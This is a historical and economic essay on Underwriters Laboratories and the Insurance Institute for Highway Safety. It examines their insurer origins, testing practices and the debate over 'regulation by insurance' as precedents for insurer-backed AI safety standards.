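# Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as precedents for insurer-made AI safety standards

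## Why insurers pay to test other companies' products

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) writes safety standards and tests products against them. It began in Chicago in 1894 as an electrical testing bureau backed by fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for the tests and put UL's mark on products that pass. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US research body that auto insurers founded in 1959 and still fund. It crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well each model protects people.

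Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety neither sell insurance nor belong to a government, yet manufacturers design products with their tests in mind. Several people who want safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore asked whether insurers could fund a similar body for it.

Some people who cite UL and IIHS as precedents for AI standards have a business interest in the comparison. Rune Kvist is chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that offers insurance, audits and a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents. He named UL and insurers' crash tests as forerunners in an interview with Goldman (2025), published in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Two AIUC founders and a consultant to the company made the same case in an opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*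 (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). The piece credits IIHS with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but that figure is weak evidence for IIHS because the institute existed for only the last four decades of the century.

Writers outside the industry also make the comparison. Weil, a law professor, argues for compulsory AI liability insurance in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), and contends that UL earned its authority while it answered to underwriters who paid for its mistakes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites IIHS as a precedent in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

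### What an insurer can do about losses

Underwriting is deciding whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. The price, called the premium, starts from the expected loss. If a factory has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fire that would cost $1 million, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. An insurer will charge that much plus its expenses and a margin.

Suppose that sprinklers would cost the owner $4,000 a year and halve the chance of fire. An uninsured owner who knew this would buy them, because they would reduce expected losses by $5,000 a year. An owner with full cover at a fixed premium would have no financial reason to buy them, because the insurer would get that saving. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in a 2003 opinion that "when someone else pays the tab, the insured will take additional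 risks".

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue quote that line in an article for the Cato Institute, then argue that insurers have good ways of dealing with the problem. The simplest is a discount. If the insurer takes $4,500 off the premium of a factory with sprinklers, the owner buys them, and the owner and the insurer are each $500 better off. In practice, auto insurers often took 20% off for cars with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the customer, through a deductible, or raise premiums for customers with bad claims records.

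Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* distinguishes seven kinds of regulatory activity by insurers: pricing, underwriting, contract design, claims management, loss-prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. In practice these overlap. An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover, refuse the customer outright, or write an exclusion, a clause that removes one kind of loss from the policy. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how waste leaves it. If an insurer finds after a claim that the customer lied on the application, it can cancel the policy and pay nothing, which is cheaper than checking every application in advance. Insurers also lobby regulators, as auto insurers did for compulsory airbags.

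Most of these tools work on the policyholder, which makes them hard to use when the danger lies in something the policyholder bought. A householder did not design the wiring in a lamp, and the fire insurer has no contract with the company that did. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that insurers who cover consumers for their own injuries rarely track which products those consumers buy or how they use them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites earlier research that found this difficult because consumers are too many and too varied to deal with individually, and are badly placed to produce the information an insurer would need. Manufacturers have that information, and there are far fewer of them. Testing a product once and publishing the result reaches all of its buyers for less than any programme of household visits would cost.

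A company that sells protection against losses still has reasons to want fewer of them. Within the term of a policy, the customer has already paid, so the insurer keeps more of the premium when there are fewer fires. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that, over a longer period, lower risk makes cover affordable to more people and steadier losses let an insurer hold less capital in reserve. Large companies also buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

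Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, however, argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers can profit from more danger because it increases demand for insurance. They give the example of ransomware, where insurers' ransom payments help finance further attacks, which lead to more insurance sales. The two arguments can both be true, because an insurer wants low insured losses this year but also wants customers to be worried enough to renew.

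### Why the bill goes to an association

Even an insurer that wants safer products will seldom fund a laboratory on its own. Suppose a test programme costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of losses across the industry, a net gain of $4 million for insurers as a group. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $0.5 million on its own claims, so paying the whole bill would leave it $0.5 million worse off, while its rivals would save $4.5 million without paying anything.

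Suppose a testing programme costs *C* and prevents losses of *B* across the industry. An insurer with a share *s* of the market gains from paying for the programme alone only if *s* × *B* is greater than *C*. If the programme costs $1 million and prevents $5 million in losses, the insurer needs more than 20% of the market. If ten equal insurers make up the market and split the cost through an association, each pays $0.1 million and saves $0.5 million.

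The association makes the programme worth paying for, but an insurer still does better by staying out. An outsider saves $0.5 million and pays nothing, while a member nets $0.4 million. With these figures the laboratory could survive many departures, since three remaining members would pay $0.33 million each and still gain, and two would break even. A durable association will probably need to give its members another reason to stay, and shared data is an obvious one. Insurers have long pooled claims records through joint bureaus, which small companies with few records of their own especially need. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister body of IIHS, compiles insurance losses by make and model of vehicle. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, HLDI's data come from companies with over 85% of the US market for private car insurance.

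Competition may also prevent insurers from keeping the $5 million. Once losses fall, a rival can offer the same customers a lower premium, and the others have to follow. If premiums drop by the full $5 million, customers get the whole benefit of the $1 million the insurers spent. Trout reports that this is a central point for Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers do much to prevent losses. They argue that an insurer that invests in its customers' safety may then lose those customers to a cheaper competitor.

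An association reduces the problem because all members pay dues, so their costs rise together and they can recover the money through premiums without being undercut by other members. Insurers can also earn the money back from a larger market. Cheaper cover attracts people who previously went without, and a safer product may sell in greater numbers, giving insurers more property or drivers to cover. That return is uncertain. At an assumed profit of 5 cents per dollar of premium, the industry would need $20 million in new premiums to recover its $1 million.

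In theory, insurers will spend more on prevention where fewer rivals can take the gains. *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly* (Hofmann, 2007) models risks in which one person's precautions also protect others, as with fire in adjoining houses. People spend too little on prevention because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, and a single insurer that covers everyone can correct this through the premiums it sets. Trout cites studies in which monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses. Mutual insurers also have a good record, because their policyholders own them and so keep the savings from prevention.

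### What a testing body can produce

The work of a laboratory reaches manufacturers in several forms, and the differences matter because people often describe all of them as "standards".

| Term | Meaning | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A written set of requirements that someone can check a product or organisation against | Nothing, until someone asks for compliance |
| Certification | A tester's statement that a product meets a standard; UL's word is "listing" | Buyers, insurers or officials who insist on it |
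| Rating | A published grade that compares products | Buyers' choices and makers' reputations; it neither permits nor forbids a sale |
| Model code | Rules that a private body drafts for governments to adopt | The law, once a state or city adopts them |
| De facto regulation | A private requirement that firms must in practice meet although no statute imposes it | The cost of going without cover, customers or premises |

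UL mainly sets standards and certifies products, while IIHS mainly rates cars. A product either earns a UL listing or doesn't, but a car with a poor IIHS grade can still be sold. Other private bodies write model codes, including the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896. Insurers also influence these codes after they are drafted, by grading how strictly each community writes and enforces its building rules. They can charge more where the grade is low, which gives local officials a reason to tighten the rules.

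Any of the other forms can become de facto regulation. If no insurer will cover a building with unlisted wiring, and no bank will lend on an uninsured building, the listing is compulsory for anyone who needs a loan. CSIS acknowledges that the people who set such terms answer to no electorate and need not weigh any public interest beyond their own losses. It replies that legislation has often been politically impossible, or out of date by the time it passed. This supports having some private rules but doesn't settle who should write them.

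### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the idea that insurers' pricing, conditions and research reduce harm as well as spread its cost. In its best-known defence, *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers often have better information than a government agency and a stronger motive to use it well, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk and an agency does not. An insurer can also reflect a precaution in the premium and let each customer decide whether to take it, so that those who can do so cheaply will, whereas an agency typically has to require it of everyone or no one. Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that insurers are always the better regulators, and they accept that the profit motive will sometimes conflict with the public interest.

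Abraham and Schwarcz answered in 2022 that this hope is exaggerated. Their main objection, applied to the factory example, is that the discount only restored an incentive that insurance had removed. It persuaded the insured owner to buy sprinklers, but an uninsured owner would have bought them anyway. They think most of the tools on the proponents' list work the same way, and that a deductible is hardly a tool at all, since it just leaves part of the loss uninsured. Trout thinks their point about deductibles is misleading, because even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest.

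Insurance can reduce harm overall only if owners would have too little reason to take precautions without it, which is often the case. An owner may believe that sprinklers cut the risk of fire by a tenth, which would make them worth $1,000 a year, less than they cost, while an insurer with records from a thousand factories knows that they cut it by more. Or a fire could spread to neighbours whose losses the owner would never have to pay. In such cases the insurer's discount leads the owner to take a precaution he would otherwise have skipped. Both camps agree that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how often and how much it achieves.

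The evidence does not settle whether insurance reduces accidents. Some of the best figures in its favour come from a study, cited by Ben-Shahar and Logue, of fuel storage tank owners who moved from government clean-up funds to private insurance because of a change in the law. Accidents fell by more than 20%, and Michigan alone avoided an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving $400 million. The study shows that tanks leak less under private insurers who price each one than under a public fund, but not whether insured tanks leak less than uninsured ones would. On the other side, Trout cites research by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from auto insurance, the business that funds IIHS. Sceptics also point to cases in which liability insurers found it cheaper to help customers avoid lawsuits than to help them avoid accidents. *Why Liability and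 Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) extends these doubts to AI.

The objection that insurers only undo damage they cause themselves barely applies to UL and IIHS, because a safer lamp or car also protects uninsured people. The other objection, that rivals will take the gains, applies fully, and insurers address it by funding the work jointly. The two bodies are therefore about the most favourable cases that supporters of regulation by insurance could choose, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from them to an insurer that writes policies for an AI company.

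The history of insurer testing is worth checking, since the theoretical literature tends to treat it briefly. In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue write that IIHS was rating the crashworthiness of new cars long before the federal government did. But according to IIHS, the federal programme of comparative crash tests started in the late 1970s, and the institute's own started in 1995. Auto insurers also did not immediately recognise their interest in safer cars. Wiley (2014), in *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior*, recounts that they first joined car makers in promoting driver education over safer vehicle design, and changed course only after injury researchers persuaded them that better cars would save more money.

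## How fire insurers and William Merrill built Underwriters Laboratories, 1894 to 1917

Fire insurers paid for UL's first laboratory, but the idea came from William Henry Merrill, an engineer whom other fire insurers had already turned down. Merrill was one of 21 students in his class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had taken courses in electrical engineering, a programme the school had started in 1882. He became an electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, and urged it to test new equipment before the public could buy it, but the Board refused.

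The fullest account of what followed is Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the company's authorised history. It takes much of its detail from the historian Scott Knowles, whose book *The Disaster Experts* (2011) was published by a university press, and from Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), to which UL held the copyright. Because these books share material, their agreement is weak evidence. Documents that UL did not write are a better check, including a speech by an insurers' president, a 1909 committee report and the findings in a tax dispute.

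### The Chicago fair and the $350 laboratory

The World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago in May 1893 with miles of electrical wiring, some of it close to walls of plaster and jute. The fair's insurers had considered refusing to cover it. Their hesitation led Daniel Burnham, who directed the construction, to strengthen the fire brigade and the water supply and to adopt stricter inspections than he had planned. Local insurers' associations also asked their counterparts in Boston for an expert, and Merrill, then in his mid-twenties, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring.

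The company history adds, citing Brearley, that the insurers went ahead with their policies at least partly because of Merrill's inspections. But Brearley's chapter on the founding doesn't connect the inspections to the insurers' decision. It says Merrill arrived in 1893 to inspect the fair's electrical installations and to solve some problems with Chicago's automatic fire alarms. The insurers' caution clearly changed the precautions at the fair, but it is less clear that Merrill's work changed their decision.

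*Our History*, published by UL Research Institutes, one of UL's successor bodies, records that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. The fair did have small electrical fires. A fire in its cold storage building also killed twelve firemen, most of whom fell when a badly designed smokestack collapsed. A wiring inspector would have had no reason to examine the smokestack.

During the fair Merrill got to know many makers of electrical equipment, and afterwards they began asking him how to confirm that their products were safe. He set up the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station, above the horses. It had a bench, a table, a few chairs and some measuring instruments, worth about $350 in all. A helper and a clerk worked with him.

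The accounts differ on who backed the bureau. According to the company history, the money came from stock fire insurers (companies owned by shareholders, as opposed to mutuals) and some of the equipment makers, whom it does not name. It again cites Brearley, whose chapter on the founding mentions only two insurers' associations, one for Chicago and one for the Middle West. Arnold (1942) gives a third version in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, a decision in which the US Board of Tax Appeals refused UL a tax exemption. According to that decision, the National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), the national association of stock fire insurers, sent an engineer to Chicago in 1893 to study the hazard. In Brearley and the company history, the NBFU became involved later, when the bureau's reports on electrical fires had impressed it enough that it gave the bureau a small allowance.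 Their version is more likely, because the bureau took the NBFU's name only after that allowance.

On 24 March 1894 Merrill signed the bureau's first test report, on an asbestos paper sold as "Noncombustible Insulation". Its maker claimed that it was fireproof and would not absorb moisture. Merrill found that it was fireproof, but that it absorbed moisture and could not count as an insulating material. He did not test for the harm asbestos dust does to the lungs, which became clear only later. In 1895 he and his assistants completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

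Merrill also looked after his backers. He hired the son of a Chicago underwriters' official to run the mailing lists, and held a reception for local insurers, where his staff showed how quickly a light bulb could set fire to a paper lampshade.

### Why fire insurers could share the cost

Fire insurers were unusually well placed to pay for a laboratory jointly because they already cooperated extensively. Riegel's *Fire Underwriters' Associations in the United States* (1916) describes how the companies pooled data to draw up "schedules", lists of the features that raised or lowered a building's premium. One schedule had 3,400 items. Local associations applied the schedules to individual buildings, and members were expected to charge the resulting rates.

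This arrangement made a laboratory useful and affordable. Insurers needed facts about wiring and sprinklers to fill in the schedules, and members who charged agreed rates could not easily undercut a rival that had spent money on research. The arrangement also drew opposition from state legislatures, and 22 states had laws against rate agreements between insurers by 1912.

The bureau's work soon spread beyond electricity. Acetylene, which came into use for lighting in the 1890s, required generators that tended to explode. Insurers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta each studied the generators and began to publish conflicting reports, so the NBFU concentrated the testing in Chicago. William Robinson, a sprinkler inspector who had led the acetylene work there, became Merrill's closest colleague. Merrill later recalled that they sat up at night checking their first sprinkler reports page by page,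 afraid of harsh criticism from engineers in the East. Instead, makers of some of the sprinklers they had faulted came to see them and began improving their products.

In November 1901 the bureau became a company, Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. Its Illinois charter allowed it to test appliances and to contract with their manufacturers about recommending the appliances to insurers. In 1903 the NBFU provided money for a site and a fireproof building on East Ohio Street. Merrill had the idea for the laboratory and ran it, but the insurers owned it. The tax board later put the NBFU's original financing of the company at about $300,000 and found that a few individuals held all the company's shares in trust for the NBFU.

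### What happened to a product

Documents from 1909 to 1923 describe much the same procedure. A manufacturer applied for a test and sent a description of the device, and UL replied with the number and sizes of samples it needed. UL usually needed only one sample of a large device but might need many of a small one. If a machine, such as an industrial boiler, was too big to ship, UL's engineers travelled to it at the manufacturer's expense.

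The laboratory's engineers tried to reproduce the worst conditions that a product might meet in use. They operated a batch of switches 6,000 times. They dropped a red-hot safe from third-storey height onto a pile of bricks, and turned a fire hose on a fire door still glowing from the furnace. Tests took between ten days and six months, and in 1916 the average was a month. A 1911 manual set the order of the report, which began with the maker's claims and the test record and ended with the device's record in service, possible improvements and conclusions.

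Knowles, quoted in the company history, said that about half of the products passed. That figure can't have held for every kind of product. *Fire Protection History-Part 69*, by the building code consultant Richard Schulte (2011), reprints a 1909 report by a committee of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). By then UL had approved 210 types of metal window frame, and only 16 others had failed, gone back to their makers or missed approval because of minor defects, a pass rate of 93%. Some of the 210 may have passed only on a second attempt, since the committee also reported that some makers had to change their designs completely.

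UL took pride in not acting as consulting engineer to manufacturers whose products failed its tests. Those manufacturers could read the standard for their class of goods, make changes and pay for another test. The company history gives no reason for this policy, but it was probably meant to keep the tests impartial. An engineer who had redesigned a switch would be a poor judge of it, and the manufacturer's competitors would have reason to complain.

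The policy was looser in practice than this suggests. Brearley writes that makers met UL's engineers before the formal test and that the engineers' criticism contributed to hundreds of successful products. He says that after four engineers suggested changes to one manufacturer's device and it passed, the manufacturer gave each of them a thousand-dollar watch, which Merrill made him take back. UL apparently told makers what was wrong and sometimes how to fix it, but did not sell design work.

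### The expert councils

Committees and councils made the final decisions on the laboratory engineers' reports. In 1909 the NFPA committee reviewed reports on fire-protection devices at quarterly meetings of 16 to 25 members, and voted by post between meetings. In a 1914 speech that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill described a single Council of 22 experts from the United States and Canada, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. UL issued no report without the Council's approval. By 1923 UL had five councils, covering fire, electrical, casualty, automobile and burglary work. The smallest had eight members and the electrical council had 48.

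Merrill wanted a council because he thought people with long experience of a product in use could draw better conclusions from test data. For example, the 1909 report describes how a floor sample in a test furnace could expand freely as it heated, whereas a floor in a real building pressed against the rest of the structure. The committee thought this explained why fire affected materials so differently in buildings and in tests, and the laboratory began working on ways to restrain its samples.

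In one passage, the company history describes council members as free of personal and business conflicts of interest, and many of them as prominent insurance underwriters. Both can be true if "conflict" means an interest in selling the product. An underwriter still had an interest in the council's decision, because if it approved a bad product, his company would pay for the resulting fires. That gave him a reason to be strict, perhaps stricter than buyers would have wanted, since they also paid for extra safety through a higher price.

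### From approval to the factory

Once a council had approved a product, UL sent the result to its branches and to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its report cards. In 1909 a subscription cost $15 a year for about 1,500 cards. The NBFU also printed free lists of approved devices, which 28 insurers' organisations distributed with their own endorsement. These organisations included the Boston Board, which had refused to pay for Merrill's laboratory about sixteen years earlier.

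At that time subscribers also received cards summarising what was wrong with products that had not won approval. Arnold found that by the late 1930s UL reported a failure only to the manufacturer. It is unclear when the practice changed. After it did, an insurer or buyer who did not find a product in the lists could not tell whether it had failed or nobody had submitted it.

Approving a sample did not guarantee that the goods the factory made later would match it. Merrill told the 1914 meeting that testing a sample was not enough, and that 60% of UL's work by then took place outside the laboratory. Its inspectors worked in about 1,000 factories in 100 industries.

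Before a maker could use UL's label, an engineer visited the factory to see whether it could produce the device to the approved design. UL then wrote a handbook for that product, gave the maker a copy and appointed a local inspector, who had to follow the handbook and could not add to its demands. The inspector checked the first batch item by item before handing over any labels. Later visits followed a regular pattern, with occasional surprise visits. The maker could not alter the product, even to improve it, without consulting UL.

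One manufacturer who made labelled goods in twelve plants told UL that its visits were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some plants ignored his instructions and some of his own inspectors never rejected anything. Correcting all the problems took three years. The story comes from Brearley's book, which promoted the label, but it fairly illustrates why a head office might want outside inspectors.

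In some industries UL also retested goods that customers had been using for months or years. Each month it tabulated the defects it found so that it could compare manufacturers. For products that could not easily carry a label, it offered inspection without one, or a new test at least once a year.

### Why makers paid, pass or fail

UL based its test fee on the amount of work involved and charged the same whether the product passed or failed. Testing a bad product cost as much as testing a good one, and charging only the makers whose products passed would have rewarded leniency. Suppose a test cost UL $100 and half of the products passed. If only successful makers paid, UL would have to charge each of them $200 to break even, and it would lose $100 on each rejection. If every maker paid $100, UL would cover its costs regardless of the result.

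The flat fee did not completely remove UL's incentive to approve products. An approval was still worth more to UL than a rejection, because a maker whose product passed went on to buy inspections and labels, while one whose product failed might never return. UL had to rely on other safeguards against leniency, such as the councils and its insurer owners. Weil's argument about UL's accountability to underwriters fits this period well.

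Manufacturers accepted these terms because a listing helped them sell. Brearley describes a 1922 auction in Brooklyn at which electrical dealers bid ten dollars a hundred for receptacles that the auctioneer said were approved. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer put them up again and got no more than four dollars. In 1909, inspection and labels had cost makers on average less than half of one per cent of the value of the goods, which would be under five cents on a ten-dollar lot. One auction in a book that UL helped produce is weak evidence for the size of the premium, but the label would have paid for itself even if the true premium was a small fraction of six dollars.

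The tax board heard evidence, less favorable to UL, that supports the same explanation. Some manufacturers had their own laboratories and so were paying for tests twice. Arnold reasoned that they would not have done this without expecting a return, and pointed to the lists, films and radio talks UL used to promote confidence in its label. Many insurers and public authorities had also come to require a listing before accepting a product.

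### The growth of the label

UL began the label service in 1906 according to Brearley and the company history, though Merrill's 1914 speech implies 1905. It supplied a few thousand labels at first. Later figures come from the 1909 committee report, Merrill's speech and Brearley's book:

| Period | Labels |
|---|---|
| Year to March 1909 | 14.4 million |
| 1912 | about 30 million |
| 1913 | about 40 million |
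| 1915 | 50 million |
| 1922 | 50 million a month |

The company history dates the last figure to 1923, but its source, Brearley, dates it to 1922. At that rate, UL was issuing twelve times as many labels as in 1915. The figures count individual items, so they grew with sales of cheap electrical goods as well as with the number of manufacturers taking part. They show that the label had become common, but do not measure how many fires it prevented.

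### The split of 1917

As the label spread, more manufacturers had reason to fight over it. UL and the makers of rubber-covered wire argued for five years about the standard for insulation. A dispute over the rubber lining of fire hose ended in court. In December 1911 the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, a fire hose maker, served a summons on the NBFU, alleging that the NBFU had damaged its business and was a monopoly in restraint of trade. George Babb, the NBFU's president, told its annual meeting in May 1912 that this was the first lawsuit in the association's history. Schulte reprints the speech in *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011).

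A charge of restraint of trade was awkward for the NBFU because its members agreed their rates through related bodies. If an insurers' laboratory rejected a hose and insurers across the country then refused to recognise it, the maker lost much of its market through what looked like a single decision. The NBFU was also a more attractive defendant than UL because it had far more money.

In December 1916 C. F. Shallcross of the NBFU met Merrill to discuss the relationship between the NBFU and UL. Shallcross wanted to keep the NBFU out of lawsuits as far as possible, and cited the wire dispute, the hose suit and a third case over acetylene equipment. Merrill was concerned because some outsiders thought UL served the insurers' agenda, and he wanted it to be independent.

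Merrill was particularly annoyed by press notices suggesting that the NBFU contributed large sums each year to UL's running costs. He wrote to Shallcross that these claims "will not bear analysis" beside UL's published accounts and would eventually backfire on the people who made them. In the same letter he praised the insurers for giving a quarter of a million dollars, and said he knew of no other business that had given as much to an enterprise chiefly concerned with public welfare. He was distinguishing the capital the insurers had provided from UL's running costs, which they had not paid.

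Babb's speech, given four and a half years before Merrill's letter, supports Merrill's account. Babb, then president of the NBFU, said the organization had paid for the buildings and equipment and received no rent or dividends, while inventors and manufacturers paid the operating expenses of the work done for them.

UL separated its finances from the NBFU's in 1917. This ended the insurers' funding, which by then was for buildings. Manufacturers' fees predate the split, although the company history calls the split a pivotal step and describes the fees as part of the new model. Manufacturers had been paying since at least 1912, and the 1901 charter already provided for contracts with them.

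It did not end the insurers' control either. Their trustees held UL's shares until 1936, when a new non-profit corporation took over its work. Thirteen of the corporation's fifteen trustees were officers of stock fire insurance companies. The NBFU had 198 votes at members' meetings, one for each of its member companies, and the other 16 voting members had one each. From 1921 to 1938 UL's chairman was a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. An appeals court upheld the tax ruling in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Minton, 1943) and described UL as "tightly controlled" by the NBFU.

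The judges had to decide whether UL was a charity in the late 1930s, so they had reason to stress how its members benefited. One member of the tax board, Murdock, dissented, impressed by UL's broad service to the public. The voting rules were not in doubt, however, and Brearley had been just as frank about the insurers' motives in UL's own 1923 book. He wrote that they had set up the laboratory "for purposes of pure self-interest" and that it was primarily a servant of underwriting.

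For about $300,000, the insurers got a laboratory that they controlled and that manufacturers paid to run. UL's members received its lists and research for free, and by the 1930s it was profitable enough that it never had to ask them for dues. As Arnold pointed out, the manufacturers passed the cost of the tests on to the people who bought their appliances.

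## How the UL mark became a condition of sale and installation

No federal law has ever required every electrical product on sale to carry UL's mark. In March 1971 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a kitchen range did not have to pass any safety test before a shop could sell it. UL's authorised history, which quotes that article, also records that UL issued 2 billion marks in 1977. Manufacturers wanted the mark because insurers, shopkeepers, building officials and, from the 1970s, federal workplace inspectors would not accept a product without it. These groups began requiring the mark at different times and for different reasons, so whether a manufacturer could do without it depended on the product, the decade and the town.

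### Insurers and retailers

Fire insurers were the first to give a UL listing practical value. Under their rating schedules, an owner who installed listed equipment might get a lower premium, so owners asked suppliers for it. This pressure reached manufacturers only indirectly.

Product liability insurers, who cover manufacturers against claims from people injured by their products, could pressure manufacturers directly. In an April 1988 rule, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, observed that manufacturers sent products to laboratories partly to meet these insurers' demands (Federal Register issue archived as *Sunshine Act Meetings*, 1988).

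Retailers had their own reasons to avoid selling dangerous goods. Sears, Roebuck, for decades the country's largest department store chain, sold thousands of UL-tested products, and its executives sat on a UL consumer board for many years. In the 1960s, UL engineer John Drengenberg tested radios that Arvin made for Sears. One cracked in an impact test, leaving a gap through which someone could touch a live part. Arvin reinforced the base, and some months later Drengenberg saw the stronger version in a Sears store. UL's testing had changed the product before many people bought it, though it is unclear from this account whether Sears had insisted on the listing or Arvin had sought it on its own.

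The evidence is more direct for Lowe's, a home improvement chain, which made UL its preferred certification agency in 2003. UL had sought this kind of arrangement. In its staff newsletter, it called for closer ties with the retailers that "drive the greatest demand for products requiring certification", and its salespeople told big chains that the mark would help them sell. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association told OSHA that it knew of several manufacturers whose sales policy was not to make any product without an independent listing.

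Foreign manufacturers felt the lack of a mark most. After the Second World War, many European goods could not reach American buyers because they had no UL label. UL inspected no overseas factories outside Great Britain until 1955, when its trustees allowed inspections wherever they were needed. Howard Kontje, later UL's chief engineer, wrote that the most important pressure behind this decision was possible antitrust action by the Department of Justice. UL's managers therefore thought the government might see withholding a nominally voluntary label as an illegal restraint of trade.

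### Codes and the officials who enforced them

The NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code, a model code for wiring. In 1914 UL, the NFPA and the NBFU agreed that UL alone would judge whether a device was technically suitable, the other two would handle the rest, and all three would cooperate on installation rules. A wiring code could therefore leave the testing of switches and sockets to UL.

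The same people often worked for both UL and the NFPA. Merrill was also president of the NFPA in 1910 and 1911. Dana Pierce, who succeeded him at UL in 1923, chaired the NFPA committee that drew up the electrical code. This overlap gave the people writing the code first-hand knowledge of how equipment failed. It also meant that the head of a laboratory was helping to write rules that would bring the laboratory customers.

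UL's research also changed what building codes could require. In 1920 its time-temperature curve became a US standard. The curve sets how hot a test furnace must be at each moment, so that walls and columns tested in different furnaces are exposed to the same temperatures. Engineers could then give almost any type of construction a fire rating, and codes could require a rating instead of having to specify a material.

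Codes left the final decision to what the NFPA calls the "authority having jurisdiction", the office or person responsible for approving equipment or an installation. This is often a city inspector, who cannot test a circuit breaker on site but can look for a label or consult a list. The mark's legal force then depends on the inspector knowing about the list and choosing to use it.

In 1959, 65 years after Merrill signed his first test report, UL's new president, Merwin Brandon, travelled around the country asking city building inspectors whether they used UL-listed materials. According to UL, "surprisingly few inspectors had even heard of the listings". UL responded with a publicity programme and sent Albert Steiner, a fire protection engineer, on a national tour to explain how it tested building materials.

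UL is the only source for this story and did not say how many inspectors Brandon met. The story is still believable because UL had little reason to invent something so unflattering. But it concerns building materials, and electrical inspectors seem to have been better informed. In 1922, 160 members of one of their associations had already toured the Chicago laboratory. Officials in the same town could therefore have expected a listing for switches but not for wall panels. By 1977 UL was sending more than 100,000 directories and supplements a year to officials and others.

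### Arc-fault circuit interrupters

The arc-fault circuit interrupter is a recent example of a product moving from the laboratory into law. An arc is a discharge of electricity across a gap, for instance where a nail has damaged a cable inside a wall. It can ignite the surrounding wood while drawing too little current to trip an ordinary circuit breaker. The interrupter detects the irregular pattern of current that an arc produces and cuts the power.

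*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, uses arc-fault circuit interrupters to show what insurer-backed standards can achieve. It reports that UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard for it, UL 1699, in late 1996. The 1999 edition of the National Electrical Code required the interrupters on circuits supplying bedroom outlets in new homes from January 2002, at least six years after UL's investigation. The requirement was binding only where a state or city adopted that edition, and a legislature could remove it.

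*Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes UL 1699 among standards that save lives. As evidence, the paper cites an estimate by engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission that arc-fault interrupters could prevent 50% or more of electrical fires. This estimate is a forecast and doesn't measure how many fires the devices have prevented.

The difference is large because the code applied mainly to new homes. Suppose builders add 1% to the housing stock each year and fit every new home with interrupters. After ten years, roughly a tenth of homes would have them. If the devices halved electrical fires in those homes, and new homes would otherwise have as many such fires as old ones, the national total would fall by about 5%. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because new wiring starts fewer fires.

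National fire statistics don't show how many fires arc-fault interrupters prevent. Fires in the United States fell by 21.6% between 2004 and 2013, and fire deaths by 21.0%, as more homes got the devices. But those totals include cooking fires, the most common kind in homes, which an arc-fault interrupter does little to prevent. Smoking also declined over those years. To isolate the interrupters' effect, a researcher would need to compare electrical fires in homes of similar age and wiring, with and without the devices.

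The example is also weaker support for insurer-funded standards than it first appears. The blueprint acknowledges that insurers no longer fund UL. Their contributions ended with the split of 1917, almost eighty years before UL 1699. Insurers deserve credit for building UL, but credit for the work on arc faults belongs to UL when it was funded by manufacturers' fees, a private code committee, and the governments that adopted the committee's code.

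### Two laboratories in the federal rules

Congress created OSHA in 1970, and the agency took many of its first safety rules from existing private codes. One rule accepted electrical equipment if it was listed by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory, such as, but not limited to," UL and the Factory Mutual laboratory. OSHA did not define the term or explain how another laboratory could qualify.

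Factory Mutual was the insurers' other major testing body. It grew out of a company that Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, founded in 1835 after his insurer refused to lower his premium in return for fire precautions. Allen and other mill owners insured and inspected one another's mills. Their successors set up a laboratory to test sprinklers and other equipment for the factories they covered. Unlike UL, the laboratory continued to belong to insurers who would pay for the damage if the equipment failed in a fire.

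By the 1980s the names of UL and Factory Mutual appeared in 23 OSHA provisions. Ten used them to define or illustrate what counted as approved equipment. The other thirteen made little or no allowance for other laboratories. For example, scaffold hoists had to meet the requirements of UL or Factory Mutual, and fire extinguishers on vehicles carrying explosives had to be listed or approved by one of the two.

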